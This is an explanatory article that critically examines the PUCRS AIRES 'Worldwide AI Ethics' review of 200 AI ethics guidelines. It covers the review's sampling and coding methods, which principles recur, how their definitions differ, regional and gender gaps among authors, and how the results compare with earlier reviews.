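# Worldwide AI Ethics: the PUCRS AIRES review of 200 AI ethics guidelines

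## What is the review, and how was it made?

*Worldwide AI Ethics* is a review of 200 documents about how people should develop, use or govern artificial intelligence (AI). Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues published it in the journal *Patterns* in October 2023. Over the preceding decade, companies, governments, universities, professional bodies and campaign groups had issued many such documents. A typical one lists a few values, such as privacy, fairness and transparency, that people who build AI systems should respect. The review uses "guidelines" for all of these documents, including codes of conduct, company policies, practical guides, government strategies and laws. A principle is any value or goal that a guideline puts forward for AI.

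The team wanted to know whether these guidelines agree with one another worldwide. For example, they asked whether companies in Silicon Valley follow the same precautions as the large Chinese technology firms, and whether the same concerns matter to users in countries with different social norms. They hoped the answer would help people drafting AI regulation. A tally of guidelines can show which values their writers chose to name, but not whether those values are the right ones or whether anybody acts on them.

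Eleven people wrote the review, most of whom worked or studied at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul (PUCRS) in Porto Alegre, southern Brazil, mainly in philosophy and law. The lead author, Nicholas Kluge Corrêa, divided his time between PUCRS and the University of Bonn. The review was produced by AIRES at PUCRS, the university's chapter of the AI Robotics Ethics Society, a non-profit organisation that began in the United States in 2018. Funding came through RAIES (Rede de Inteligência Artificial Ética e Segura), a research network supported by a Brazilian state foundation and the national research council. Some of the researchers also had German exchange funding.

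These funding details come from the preprint, the publicly posted draft of the paper, which Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022) released in June 2022 and revised six times. The last revision dates from February 2024, four months after the journal article. The preprint describes some steps of the method more fully than the article, and the two differ in a few places.

### The reviews it builds on

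Three earlier comparisons of AI guidelines served as models for the review. The largest was by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) of ETH Zurich, who adapted a protocol from medical research for finding and screening literature. They searched four web pages that collect links to guidelines, then the first 200 Google results, then the references in the documents they had found, and added new releases until April 2019. This gave them 84 documents. They saw convergence on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy), but large differences in how they were interpreted.

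Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 documents to see what the major guidelines cover and omit, and whether they affect practice. He excluded documents more than five years old, most texts about a single country, guidelines on big data, algorithms or robotics, and most company policies. He kept the short lists from Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and IBM because media coverage had made them well known. In the third comparison, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and four colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center sorted the contents of 36 documents into eight themes. Corrêa and colleagues credit them with being among the first to include Latin American documents, and with tracing how definitions of the same principle vary between documents.

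Worldwide AI Ethics criticises earlier reviews for their sample size, selection and data. The criticism of sample size is fair, though the paper acknowledges that 200 documents is still a small sample of what exists. It also objects to "popularity-based filtering", arguing that a study of worldwide agreement should include as many viewpoints as possible. If a reviewer picks only prominent guidelines, any agreement among them may only be agreement among prominent institutions. This objection reasonably describes Hagendorff, who kept the documents that had "proven to be relevant in the international discourse", though that choice made sense for his purposes. The objection seems misplaced for Jobin and colleagues, whom the paper also names, because their criteria were language, an institutional author, an explicit reference to AI and a stated ethical position. Their use of a search engine arguably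 favoured popular pages, but Worldwide AI Ethics shares that limitation because it relied on search engines too.

The third complaint is that none of the earlier teams released a dataset that would let others replicate the findings, which makes the studies "irreproducible". This goes too far. Hagendorff printed a table of 21 documents and 22 issues, with a mark wherever a document discusses an issue, so anyone can recount his results. A recount shows a small discrepancy in the 2023 review, where the team quotes him as finding accountability, privacy and justice each in 77% of his documents and transparency in 68%. His table has 17 marks for each of the first three and 15 for transparency, which would be 81% and 71% of 21 documents. The quoted figures fit a total of 22, so they probably come from a slightly different version of his paper. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019) had also announced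 in June 2019 that it would publish its dataset over the summer. The Brazilian team could fairly claim to have a larger dataset, in a form that others could download, filter and extend.

### Where the 200 documents came from

The team started with two public collections. The *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, compiled by the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, had 167 entries. Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles, which Yi Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu introduced in 2018, had 90. After removing duplicates, the team looked for more documents with search engines and automated web scraping, using phrases such as "Artificial Intelligence Principles", "Robotics Ethics", "Data Ethics" and "Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct". They included guidelines on data science, robotics and software development, which Hagendorff and the Harvard group had left out, but excluded academic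 papers on AI ethics.

It is less clear how Corrêa and colleagues arrived at 200 documents. The two collections have 257 entries between them, so at least 57 must have been dropped, and more if the web searches added any. Corrêa and colleagues do not report how many duplicates they removed, how many documents the searches added, or how far down the search results they read, so a reader could follow the general plan of their search but could not check each step. Jobin and colleagues, by contrast, report how they found all 84 of their documents: 27 through the link pages, 28 through Google, 17 through citations and 12 as late additions.

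The inventory also has quirks that may carry over into a sample built on it. Its documents vary widely in kind, and include a New York Times article, a Hippocratic oath for data scientists and a binding Canadian government directive. It lists the Internet Society's 2017 policy paper twice and a paper on gender inclusion under two different organisations. The 2023 article describes a check for duplicates between the two collections, but it is not clear whether that check would have caught duplicates within the inventory.

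The inventory's date matters more, because AlgorithmWatch last updated it in April 2020. The project had no dedicated funding, and an attempt at crowdsourcing failed. In April 2024 AlgorithmWatch stopped taking submissions and left the site up as an archive. Any guideline from after spring 2020 could therefore reach the review only through the smaller collection or the web searches. Nearly two thirds of the sample dates from 2017 to 2019. Some of that peak is surely real, but the small number of later documents is weak evidence that interest declined.

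According to the article, the team also limited the sample to documents available in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish, either originally or in translation. The first version of the preprint, from June 2022, lists six languages, including Chinese. The February 2024 version gives the number as six in one place and four in another, but names five. The article's list is the safest guide, and it means that a guideline written in Chinese could enter the sample only if somebody had translated it into one of those five languages.

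### From reading to 17 principle groups

The team then coded the documents, reading each one and recording its features under fixed headings. In the first phase, ten researchers split the documents among themselves. For each document, they noted the institution behind it, the type of institution, the country and region, the year, the length in words, the principles it advocates, and how it describes each one. Software later estimated the gender of named authors from their first names.

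So that the coders would know what to look for, the team drew up a list of principles from the earlier reviews. It had 17 entries. The final list also has 17, but this is a coincidence, because the contents changed a good deal in the second phase:

- Accessibility, diversity and inclusion, which had been separate entries, became one group, and auditability joined transparency and explainability. These mergers took the list from 17 to 14.
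- Solidarity disappeared as a heading, which left 13.
- Four groups were new: the rights of children and adolescents, human formation and education, labour rights, and truthfulness. That brought the total back to 17.

The team also added related ideas to several of the remaining entries and lengthened their names to match. For instance, they expanded "Freedom/autonomy" to include democratic values and technological sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to supply its own technology.

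The team created a group for a principle only if it had more than ten mentions in the sample and did not fit into an existing group without redefining that group. The first condition is easy to apply, but the second requires judgement. Whether "inclusion" belongs under "diversity" or "fairness", for example, depends on how one reads those words. In the preprint, Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of the categories was subjective. A different team could have sorted the same documents into 14 or 20 groups, so the number 17 reflects how finely this team divided the material rather than how many values the guidelines contain.

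Such decisions can hide principles that some guidelines appeal to. Solidarity, for example, is missing from the final list, and the team does not explain why. Rarity may not explain it. Jobin and colleagues found solidarity in only 6 of their 84 documents, but at that rate a sample of 200 would contain about 14 cases, which is above the threshold. They also found that guidelines mostly raise solidarity in connection with jobs and the labour market, so the team may have put it in the new group for labour rights, though this is a guess.

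To write a definition for each group, the team counted recurring sequences of words in the descriptions that the coders had collected, a technique called n-gram analysis. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. The phrase "companies protect sensitive personal data" contains two 4-grams: "companies protect sensitive personal" and "protect sensitive personal data". A program first removes words that carry little information here, such as "the", "and" and "AI", then counts how often each sequence occurs across all the descriptions in a group. The article charts the 20 most frequent 4-grams in the 137 descriptions for privacy. The team used the counts to see which ideas recurred in a group, then wrote the definition themselves. They did not use the program to decide which principles belonged together.

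In the second phase, one team member reviewed the whole sample, checked the first-phase work and refined the list of principles. They also classified each document by its content, the form of regulation it proposes, its legal force, and whether it addresses present or future risks. The team settled doubtful classifications by consensus. In all, it recorded 13 features for each document.

### How much weight the coding can bear

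Corrêa and colleagues call their work a meta-analysis, but the term can mislead. In medicine or psychology, a meta-analysis pools the numerical results of several studies of one question, such as the effect of a drug, into a single estimate, giving more weight to the more precise studies. The team instead coded documents and counted them. "Scoping review", the term Jobin and colleagues chose for their own study, would describe this work better.

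Each document counts once in the review's percentages, whatever its length or influence. Hagendorff recorded lengths from 75 words, for Microsoft's list of principles, to more than 108,000, for a report by the engineers' association IEEE. A bare mention of fairness in the first counts as much as a chapter on it in the second. The sample is also not random, so the percentage of documents that advocate a principle describes this collection and can't be used to infer a figure, with a margin of error, for all the guidelines in the world.

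Having one person review everything was a sensible way to make the work of ten coders consistent, but the coding could still be consistently wrong. If that reviewer took a generous view of what counts as "human-centred", they presumably did so for all 200 documents. This should affect comparisons within the sample, such as between companies and governments, less than the overall level of any one percentage. The usual safeguard is to have two people code the same documents independently and measure how closely their results match.

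A raw percentage of matches would flatter the coders. Suppose that two of them each mark a principle as present in 80% of documents, entirely at random. They will still agree on 68% of the documents, because both say "present" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "absent" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

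A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Corrêa and colleagues report no such value, and their procedure would not have produced one, because no two people coded the same documents independently. In the first phase, the coders worked on different documents, and in the second, the reviewer checked existing codes. The team acknowledges that some of its classifications remain open to interpretation.

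Jobin and colleagues give no agreement coefficient in their methods section either, but they did have two researchers work on the grouping. One of them tagged 3,457 passages, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. The two then sorted the tags into thirteen categories, which were merged into eleven. Jobin and colleagues also published the words that fall under each principle. "Diversity", for instance, counted towards justice.

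This matters little for a document's country or year. It matters somewhat for privacy, which guidelines tend to mention by name, and much more for human-centredness, which the 2023 article describes as a "catch-all" category.

The article defines the description of a principle as the words a document uses to define or support it, but in the preprint Corrêa and colleagues add that the coders paraphrased the definitions. Unlike the Harvard group, they did not want to split principles into sub-principles, because most of the documents came from Western Europe and North America and the resulting categories would have carried that bias. The word-sequence (n-gram) counts were based on these descriptions. If one coder habitually summarised passages on privacy as "protection of personal data", the phrase would rise in the rankings whether or not the original documents used it, and translation into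 English would add to the effect. The counts are therefore better evidence of what the coders took the guidelines to mean than of the guidelines' wording. Comparing the exact wording of two guidelines requires the originals.

### The dataset and the dashboard

The team put its records into two interactive dashboards, one in Microsoft's Power BI and one in Dash, an open-source programming library. Users can filter all the charts by country, type of institution or principle, and combine these filters. For example, they can see which principles non-governmental organisations mention most, or which institutions support the least popular principles. Hagendorff's printed table and the Harvard group's graphics could not be filtered this way. Each document has an entry with a short abstract and a link to the source, and a separate page gathers all the descriptions of a given principle.

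The code is on GitHub, and Corrêa and colleagues deposited the original data at Zenodo, a public research archive that gives each deposit a permanent identifier. The article links to dashboards on the AIRES website, while the February 2024 preprint links to a page on GitHub. The Zenodo copy is the better choice for lasting use because it does not depend on a research group keeping its website running.

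Another researcher can use these files to recalculate every percentage, regroup the principles or add new guidelines, which is an advance on the earlier reviews. The files alone aren't enough to check whether the coders read the documents correctly. Someone would have to recode a sample of the 200 documents without looking at the existing entries, then compare the results.

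## Which principles do the guidelines share, and do they mean the same things by them?

Five of the 17 principle groups appear in at least two thirds of the 200 guidelines: transparency, safety, fairness, privacy and accountability. Labour rights, truthfulness, intellectual property and the rights of children each appear in fewer than a fifth. The table shortens the definitions that Corrêa and colleagues wrote for the groups.

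| Principle group | What it asks for | Share of guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, explainability, auditability | Openness about how a system, and the organisation behind it, works, in terms non-experts can follow, with audits where necessary | 82.5% |
| Reliability, safety, security, trustworthiness | Systems that are demonstrably safe and robust, so that users can trust them | 78% |
| Justice, equity, fairness, non-discrimination | Fair treatment regardless of sensitive attributes such as race, and less bias in algorithms | 75.5% |
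| Privacy | Personal control over what others learn about one, including informed consent, anonymity and limits on data collection | 68.5% |
| Accountability, liability | Developers and deployers who comply with regulators and answer for the effects of their systems | 67% |
| Beneficence, non-maleficence | Human welfare as the goal of AI, and the avoidance of harm (both terms come from medical ethics) | – |
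| Cooperation, fair competition, open source | Joint action among those involved in AI, and free exchange of data, knowledge and patent rights | – |
| Dignity, human rights | Proper treatment and respect for every individual | – |
| Diversity, inclusion, pluralism, accessibility | AI that people of any gender, ethnicity, orientation or disability can use and help develop | – |
| Freedom, autonomy, democratic values, technological sovereignty | Human decisions that stay in human hands, individually and collectively, and countries that can supply their own technology | – |
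| Human formation, education | Access for all to the knowledge that building and using AI requires | – |
| Human-centredness, alignment | Systems that fit human values, often a catch-all for other principles | – |
| Sustainability | Attention to future generations, the environment and non-human life | – |
| Labour rights | Protection of workers' rights where AI mediates or augments work | 19.5% |
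| Truthfulness | AI that gives truthful information and does not deceive people | 8.5% |
| Intellectual property | Property rights over AI products and what they generate | 7% |
| Children's and adolescents' rights | Protection of young people and awareness of their vulnerability | 6% |

The eight groups without a figure fall between accountability and labour rights. Their exact counts appear only in a chart and in the dataset, but subtraction gives a rough average. Corrêa and colleagues report that the dataset holds more than 1,400 definitions, and there seems to be one for each document that advocates a group (privacy has 137 definitions, which is 68.5% of 200). The nine groups with stated shares account for 825. That leaves at least 575 for the other eight, or about 72 documents each on average, which is 36% of the sample. The total also implies that the average guideline advocates about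 seven of the 17 groups.

### How the results compare with earlier reviews

Four of the top five also ranked high in the three earlier reviews, though their shares vary a good deal:

| Principle | Corrêa and colleagues (200 documents) | Jobin and colleagues (84) | Hagendorff (21) | Harvard group (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 82.5% | 87% | 71% | 94% |
| Fairness or justice | 75.5% | 81% | 81% | 100% |
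| Privacy | 68.5% | 56% | 81% | 97% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 67% | 71% | 81% | 97% |

Corrêa and colleagues present safety as an addition to the leading principles of Jobin and Hagendorff, and note that it was also in the Harvard group's top five, at about 80%. It appears new partly because the reviews group principles differently. Jobin and colleagues counted safety and security under "non-maleficence", the avoidance of harm, which they found in 71% of their documents. They treated trust as a separate principle, at 33% according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Corrêa and colleagues instead grouped safety, security and trust with reliability, and paired non-maleficence with beneficence. A requirement for secure systems would therefore count towards avoiding harm in one review and towards reliability in the other.

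The fairness figures have the same problem. Jobin's category covers 16 terms, including diversity, inclusion and accessibility, which are a separate group in the 2023 review. So the lower share in the later review doesn't show that support for fairness fell.

Privacy has the widest range, from 56% to 97%. Jobin and colleagues listed only "privacy" and "personal or private information" under it. According to *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020), the Harvard group's privacy theme combined eight principles, including consent, the right to erasure, and support for data protection laws. A broader category will include more documents. The Harvard group also chose prominent documents, which may be more thorough, and the two effects can't be separated using the totals alone.

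### Differences by region, institution and year

The ranking of the principles varies little by region. Corrêa and colleagues found the same top five in North America and Europe. In Asia, beneficence came fifth, appearing in 74% of documents, and accountability came sixth with 70%, which is still higher than its share in the whole sample. Most of the Asian documents are the 23 from East Asia, and in a group of about that size, the four-point gap between the two principles amounts to a single document.

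The United States and the United Kingdom share their top five principles but differ on the next two, which are freedom (38%) and beneficence (34.4%) in the 58 American documents, and cooperation (45.8%) and diversity (41.6%) in the 24 British ones. The British percentages represent 11 and 10 documents, so their order means little.

The comparison between types of institution rests on larger groups. Governments most often call for transparency (89.5% of their documents), private companies for reliability (87.5%), and civil society organisations for fairness (88.2%). The civil society figure is the furthest from the overall share. Fairness appears in 30 of the 34 civil society documents, compared with about 26 if they matched the average for the whole sample. These preferences are understandable, since companies have a commercial reason to promise that their products work, and many campaign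 groups exist to defend people against unfair treatment. All three principles are in the overall top five, so the institutions differ more in emphasis than in which principles they name.

The changes over time are larger. In 2014, the leading principles were fairness, reliability and dignity, and transparency was not in the top ten. Accountability, beneficence and privacy drew more attention in 2016. Accountability led in 2017, and transparency led in 2018. The rankings for the early years are based on few documents.

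Corrêa and colleagues suggest that public controversies may have caused some of these shifts. In 2016, journalists reported that COMPAS, an American program for predicting reoffending, wrongly labeled black defendants high-risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a person, and the news broke that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising. But these events match the shifts only loosely. Transparency was the leading principle in 2018, even though Cambridge Analytica was a privacy scandal, and accountability led in 2017, after a COMPAS story that was about racial bias.

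In the preprint, Corrêa and colleagues offer another explanation. Researchers had worked for years on making machine learning models interpretable and had developed some techniques. It is easier to profess concern about a problem one has some idea how to solve than about truthfulness or labour rights, which nobody knew how to begin addressing. This seems more plausible than the explanation based on scandals, at least for transparency, but the team did not test it.

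### When the same word has different definitions

Guidelines that mention transparency can mean different things by it, which a count of principles doesn't show. Corrêa and colleagues compare two definitions. The Chinese technology company Tencent calls for algorithmic audits, a right to know, sufficient information about a system's purpose, function, limits and impact, and explanations of decisions "when appropriate". The consultancy PwC wants people to be able to inspect the underlying models, explore the training data and see the reasoning behind each decision, with explanations suited to regulators, data scientists, business sponsors and consumers.

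Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans. It publishes the system's purpose and known limits and pays for an independent audit, but it doesn't give rejected applicants reasons because it considers doing so inappropriate. The bank could argue that it meets Tencent's definition, but it would clearly fail PwC's. Corrêa and colleagues note, however, that PwC's definition includes neither audits nor any notion of a right or duty, so it isn't simply a stricter version of Tencent's.

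Fairness also has different meanings across the guidelines. The Internet Society's 2017 policy paper links it to socio-economic opportunities for everybody, while the AI Forum of New Zealand defines it as the absence of unjust harm. A diagnostic tool that works equally well for all patients but is affordable only for rich hospitals might be fair in the second sense and not in the first. A government that adopted the first definition would have to consider who gets access to AI, whereas under the second it could limit itself to preventing harm.

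Differences over what accountability means would matter most in court. Most guidelines assign it to developers, as a Latin American declaration of AI principles does. Some also assign it to users and even to algorithms, and Corrêa and colleagues cite the software company Sage as an example. An algorithm can't pay damages, so assigning it responsibility makes it less clear whom an injured person should sue.

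Most of these definitions are compatible despite their differences, but some definitions of privacy are closer to opposites. Corrêa and colleagues repeat the Harvard group's example of two documents that a tally would count under privacy: a 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards accepts that AI may obtain more information about people than they agreed to share, whereas an Indian strategy paper argues that the population must learn enough about data collection to give effective consent.

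The team picked the examples from its sample because they "most sparked curiosity". The examples show that guidelines can mean different things by the same principle, but not how often this happens. Most guidelines may mean much the same thing by transparency, and Tencent and PwC may be exceptions.

Corrêa and colleagues have taken a first step towards a more systematic comparison of the 1,400 definitions. They used an OpenAI model to turn each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then reduced the embeddings to three dimensions so that readers could see the definitions as points in space. The more tightly the definitions of fairness cluster, apart from those of other principles, the more likely it is that the guidelines mean similar things by it. But the plot is only suggestive evidence, because the reduction distorts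 distances and the definitions are partly the coders' paraphrases. It would also probably miss small differences with large consequences, such as that between "when appropriate" and "each decision".

### Do the counts show a consensus?

The 2023 article speaks of "areas of consensus", but how high a percentage looks depends partly on how many principles a group contains. Take three values that each appear in 40% of guidelines, independently of one another. A given guideline lacks any one of them with probability 0.6 and lacks all three with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. If a reviewer merges the three into one group, the group appears in

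1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

or 78% of guidelines. No value has majority support, yet the merged group looks like a near-consensus. In practice, values rarely appear independently. If the same 40% of guidelines mention all three, merging adds nothing, and if the guidelines that mention one tend to omit the others, the total can rise even further.

The review counts reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness together, and 78% of the guidelines mention at least one of them. If the four were equally common and independent, each would appear in only about 32% of guidelines. They surely overlap more than independent principles would, so the real shares are probably higher, but the published total isn't enough to calculate them.

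Merging principles into groups also affects the ranking. Four of the top five groups combine several named principles, while each of the bottom four consists of one. Privacy's 68.5% is therefore arguably more impressive than reliability's 78%, because privacy was merged with almost no other principles. Merging can't explain the whole order, since diversity and freedom are also broad groups and didn't reach the top five, and a few extra synonyms wouldn't lift children's rights from 6% to the top.

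Even if a clear majority of guidelines advocated each of the top five principles, a majority might not advocate all five. Based on the percentages alone, the share that does could be anywhere from zero to 67%. It would be about 22% if the five principles occurred independently, but it is probably higher because a long document is likely to mention more principles. Anyone with the dataset could calculate this share, which would be better evidence about worldwide consensus than any of the five separate percentages.

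The counts also don't show which principle takes priority when two conflict. PwC's version of transparency lets people explore the data used to train a system, which conflicts with privacy if those data are medical records. A guideline that lists both principles adds one to each count, whether it always puts privacy first or doesn't rank them. Two institutions with identical lists could therefore make opposite decisions about the same system.

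The results also depend on how principles are counted. *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) used software to analyse the full text of 436 English-language documents instead of coding them by hand. Every document had appeared in at least one earlier review or collection, so the study's method is more independent of earlier work than its sample is. When the documents were filtered with Jobin's keywords, trust ranked first with 279 and transparency second with 257. Justice and fairness had only 78, or 18%, behind both sustainability and dignity. Yet the paper also reports that "fair" or "fairness" occurs in 72% of the documents. The filter must have required more than the word alone, so how common fairness appears to be depends heavily on the matching rule.

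Gornet and colleagues also looked at which words occur together. They found that documents about transparency or trust had much the same mix of technical, legal and business vocabulary as the whole collection. They conclude that these terms have spread so widely that they no longer distinguish one group of documents from another. A high count may therefore partly reflect how standard a word has become. This still shows some agreement, since nobody seems to want to publish a guideline against transparency, but it is an easy point to agree on.

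In a July 2023 summary, lead author Corrêa wrote that consensus is hard to establish because the parties have diverse perspectives and the language of principles is abstract. The team went further in its February 2024 preprint, stating that ethical principles "cannot be universalized". They still argue that the 17 groups can guide lawmakers by indicating the minimum requirements that future legislation should protect. They also cite the researcher Elizabeth Seger, who defends principles as a starting point for regulation that leaves room for cultural context.

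This is a reasonable case for using the counts modestly. A law has to define its terms anyway, so a legislator can work from a shared list of topics without shared definitions. But frequency is a poor guide to what belongs on the list, and the team doesn't apply it consistently. It treats the common principles as minimum requirements, but it treats the low counts for labour rights, sustainability and truthfulness as neglect that needs correcting. In both cases, the team seems to rely on its own view of what matters, which may well be right but needs a separate argument.

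### Present and future risks

The team also classified each guideline by the kind of risk that motivates it. Short-term concerns are problems with existing AI, such as discrimination, opacity and loss of privacy. Long-term concerns involve systems that do not exist yet, such as superintelligent AI or AI that threatens human survival. A mixed category covers guidelines that address both current and future problems. Corrêa and colleagues classified 47% of the guidelines as short-term, 52% as mixed and 1.5% as long-term (the article also gives this last figure as 2%).

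Worldwide AI Ethics reports that academic institutions supply 66% of the long-term group and non-profit organisations 33%, and infers that these institutions think more about the long term. But the long-term group is 1.5% of the 200 documents, or three documents, so the finding appears to rest on two from academic institutions and one from a non-profit. Reclassifying one of them could overturn it. The result for companies is more robust, since they wrote 24% of the whole sample but 33% of the short-term group, or about 31 documents.

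Corrêa and colleagues call the lack of attention to safety in the field "alarming". The 1.5% of guidelines that discuss only future risks is weak support for this, because it leaves out those that discuss both future and present risks. Adding that mixed category would overcount, because a guideline can fall into it by discussing job losses, environmental sustainability or autonomous weapons without mentioning superintelligence. The share that discusses the more extreme risks could therefore be anywhere between 1.5% and about half. Gornet and colleagues found "artificial general intelligence" or its abbreviation in about 7% of their documents, which suggests that the share is nearer the bottom of this range.

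The team's other evidence is that only about 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, concerned safety. This count includes work on fairness and privacy, which the review classifies as short-term concerns, so it is weak evidence of how much attention researchers paid to long-term ones.

### Truthfulness and other rare principles after 2022

Most of the sample predates the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request. Corrêa and colleagues observe that it makes truthfulness more urgent and much of the guidelines' discussion outdated. Only 17 of the 200 documents include truthfulness as a principle, and the sample can't show whether institutions have since responded.

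A more recent list gives no sign of a change. The Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, published seven principles for ethical AI under the headings of accountability, transparency, fairness, privacy, sustainability, human-centred development and human oversight (DCO, 2025). Truthfulness, intellectual property and children's rights have no heading of their own. But safety, which came second in the 2023 review, has none either, and the text under a heading may cover more than its title. One organisation's list is also too little to establish a trend.

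## Who wrote the guidelines, and which regions are missing?

Western Europe and North America supplied 132 of the 200 guidelines, or 66%. The table shows how many guidelines Corrêa and colleagues found from each region.

| Origin | Documents | Share | Largest contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 69 | 34.5% | United States 58, Canada 11 |
| Western Europe | 63 | 31.5% | United Kingdom 24, Germany 20 |
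| East Asia | 23 | 11.5% | China 11, Japan 8 |
| Intergovernmental bodies | 13 | 6.5% | UN agencies, NATO |
| Latin America | 7 | 3.5% | Brazil 3 |
| India | 1 | 0.5% | – |
| Africa | 1 | 0.5% | – |

The other 23 documents presumably come from parts of Europe, Asia and Oceania for which the article gives no total. All the North American documents come from two countries, and the United States alone has more than eight times as many as Latin America.

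The sample covers 37 countries, but 13 of them produced 77% of the documents. The other 24 produced 25 documents (12.5%), or about one each. Filtering the dashboard by one of these 24 countries will usually show the work of a single institution, which is weak evidence about the country as a whole.

Governments and private companies each wrote 48 documents (24%). Civil society organisations wrote 34, other non-profits 32 and academic institutions 25. No single institution wrote a large share. IBM wrote five, Microsoft four and UNESCO three, and most of the others wrote one or two.

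The mix of organisations varies by country and region. In North America, companies wrote 24 of the 69 documents, non-profits 18 and governments 12. Companies also lead in Germany, with six of 20, followed by civil society organisations with four. In China, academic institutions wrote five of the 11.

Half of the company guidelines and more than half of the non-profit ones come from North America, compared with a quarter of the government ones. So the review's finding that companies most often call for reliability is largely about North American companies.

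The five academic documents from China do not show that the state left AI ethics to universities, because the line between university and state is less clear there. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, points out that scholars hold the most important positions on China's AI ethics committees. Xue Lan, for example, directs a science policy institute and chairs the national committee that drafted the government's principles for responsible AI.

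### The named authors

Two thirds of the documents (132) name no individual author. In the remaining 68, Corrêa and colleagues classified 549 names as male (66%) and 281 as female (34%). Academic institutions had the most even split, with 62% male names.

The team used an online service to predict each person's most likely nationality from their name, and also took the document's country of origin into account. A second service predicted gender from first name and nationality together, because some names are used for different genders in different countries. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States.

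For the June 2022 preprint, Corrêa and colleagues used a different method. They searched for each author online and judged gender from names and profile pictures, counting 561 men and 281 women, with 128 unsigned documents. The two results are close enough that the choice of method hardly affects the overall split. However, both methods could misclassify individuals in ways that cancel out in the totals, and neither relies on how people identify themselves. Both also classify everyone as male or female, so the counts leave out non-binary authors, as the team acknowledges.

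The 830 names average about 12 per signed document, so a few reports with very long author lists could strongly affect the result. The gap may be wider in the unsigned documents, as Corrêa and colleagues suggest, but it could also be narrower. For comparison, the article reports that women earned 18% of American computer science degrees between 2008 and 2017 and held about 20% of AI professorships at leading universities. By that standard, women's 34% share of the named authors is higher than their share of the technical field, though still far from half.

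### Why some regions are missing

Corrêa and colleagues set out to cover more of the world than earlier reviews, and they criticised Jobin and colleagues for including no Latin American documents. They found seven themselves, but the overall distribution barely changed, and they concede that they "seem unable to escape this result".

A region may be missing because its institutions wrote few guidelines, because the search failed to find them, or because the debate there took forms that the review excluded, such as journal articles or legislation. If few guidelines exist, the sample represents the world's guidelines fairly well. If the search missed them, the percentages for each principle may be wrong too. If the debate took other forms, collecting more guidelines wouldn't help.

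The search method certainly contributed to the regional gaps, because a review that begins with existing inventories starts with whatever gaps they have. According to the preprint, the AlgorithmWatch inventory had only two documents from southern Africa and southern Asia, and none from Latin America. The team's web searches could only partly fill such gaps, because the search phrases listed in the article are all in English, which makes documents with Spanish or Arabic titles harder to find.

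Latin America is a rough test of how far a team can correct for this. The seven Latin American documents must have come from outside that inventory, and the team's location and languages probably helped them find these documents. The researchers still found only seven, which suggests that Latin American institutions had published relatively few guidelines, or at least few that were easy to find online.

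Another collection has a similar skew. For *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) inspected more than 350 reports and websites and chose 100, partly for diversity of countries. Of the 521 mentions of principles they counted, 167 (32%) came from the United States. South Africa, the only African country, had six, apparently all from one policy brief. Their country list doesn't include Brazil, where the PUCRS team had found three documents. This only partly confirms the review's result, since teams that search in similar ways tend to miss the same documents.

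Corrêa and colleagues point out that China supplied only 11 guidelines, although it published 102,161 AI papers in 2019, compared with 74,386 from the United States. They suspect that language and unfamiliarity with Chinese sources explain the difference. The number of AI papers is weak evidence for this, because a country can do a lot of AI research without writing about its ethics.

Zhu's evidence is more direct. He searched the main Chinese academic database for articles on AI ethics in leading social science journals from 2011 to 2020. He found 328, nearly all from 2019 and 2020, and analysed 262 of them. Even a thorough search for guidelines would have missed this debate, because it took place in journal articles.

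The Chinese articles also have somewhat different priorities. Privacy came first, with 99 articles, followed by equality with 95 and threats to human agency with 88. Transparency, which leads the review's ranking, came tenth with 37. The percentages aren't comparable, because an article analysing a problem is a different kind of text from a list of principles, but the difference in transparency's rank is large.

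India is harder to explain. Corrêa and colleagues note that it came third in a ranking of national AI activity and has a high concentration of AI talent, but these are again weak evidence about guidelines. Language seems an unlikely reason, since the Indian government's strategy paper is in English and the Harvard group had already discussed it.

For Africa, the team relies on a 2022 paper by Kiemde and Kora, who reported that 17 of the 55 African Union states had data protection and privacy laws. They also listed papers on AI ethics in Africa and noted that Mauritius was the first African state to publish an AI strategy. The laws and papers are evidence of a debate, but the review collected neither. A national strategy is the kind of document it did collect, so the search missed the Mauritian one unless that is the single African entry.

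The figure of 17 was probably already too low. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that about 38 African countries have data protection laws, and *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Shehu and Onunwa, 2025) gives 35. The African Union stated in 2024 that a third of these laws dated from the previous five years, which implies that more than 20 existed by 2019. The higher count strengthens the argument that African governments were active on privacy, but it doesn't show that they had a position on AI as a whole. Okolo and Raji consider these laws insufficient for regulating AI.

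African institutions also seem to have written few guidelines, though Corrêa and colleagues give this possibility less weight. Okolo and Raji count about 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, but several of these documents, including Nigeria's and Zambia's from 2024, appeared after the review closed its sample. In a survey for *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025), most respondents said their institutions had not adopted AI ethics guidelines, though some may not have known of any, since awareness of AI policy was low. The evidence is clearer for the Pacific islands, where Okolo and Raji found no standalone AI governance framework in any of 14 countries, though Fiji plans one by 2027.

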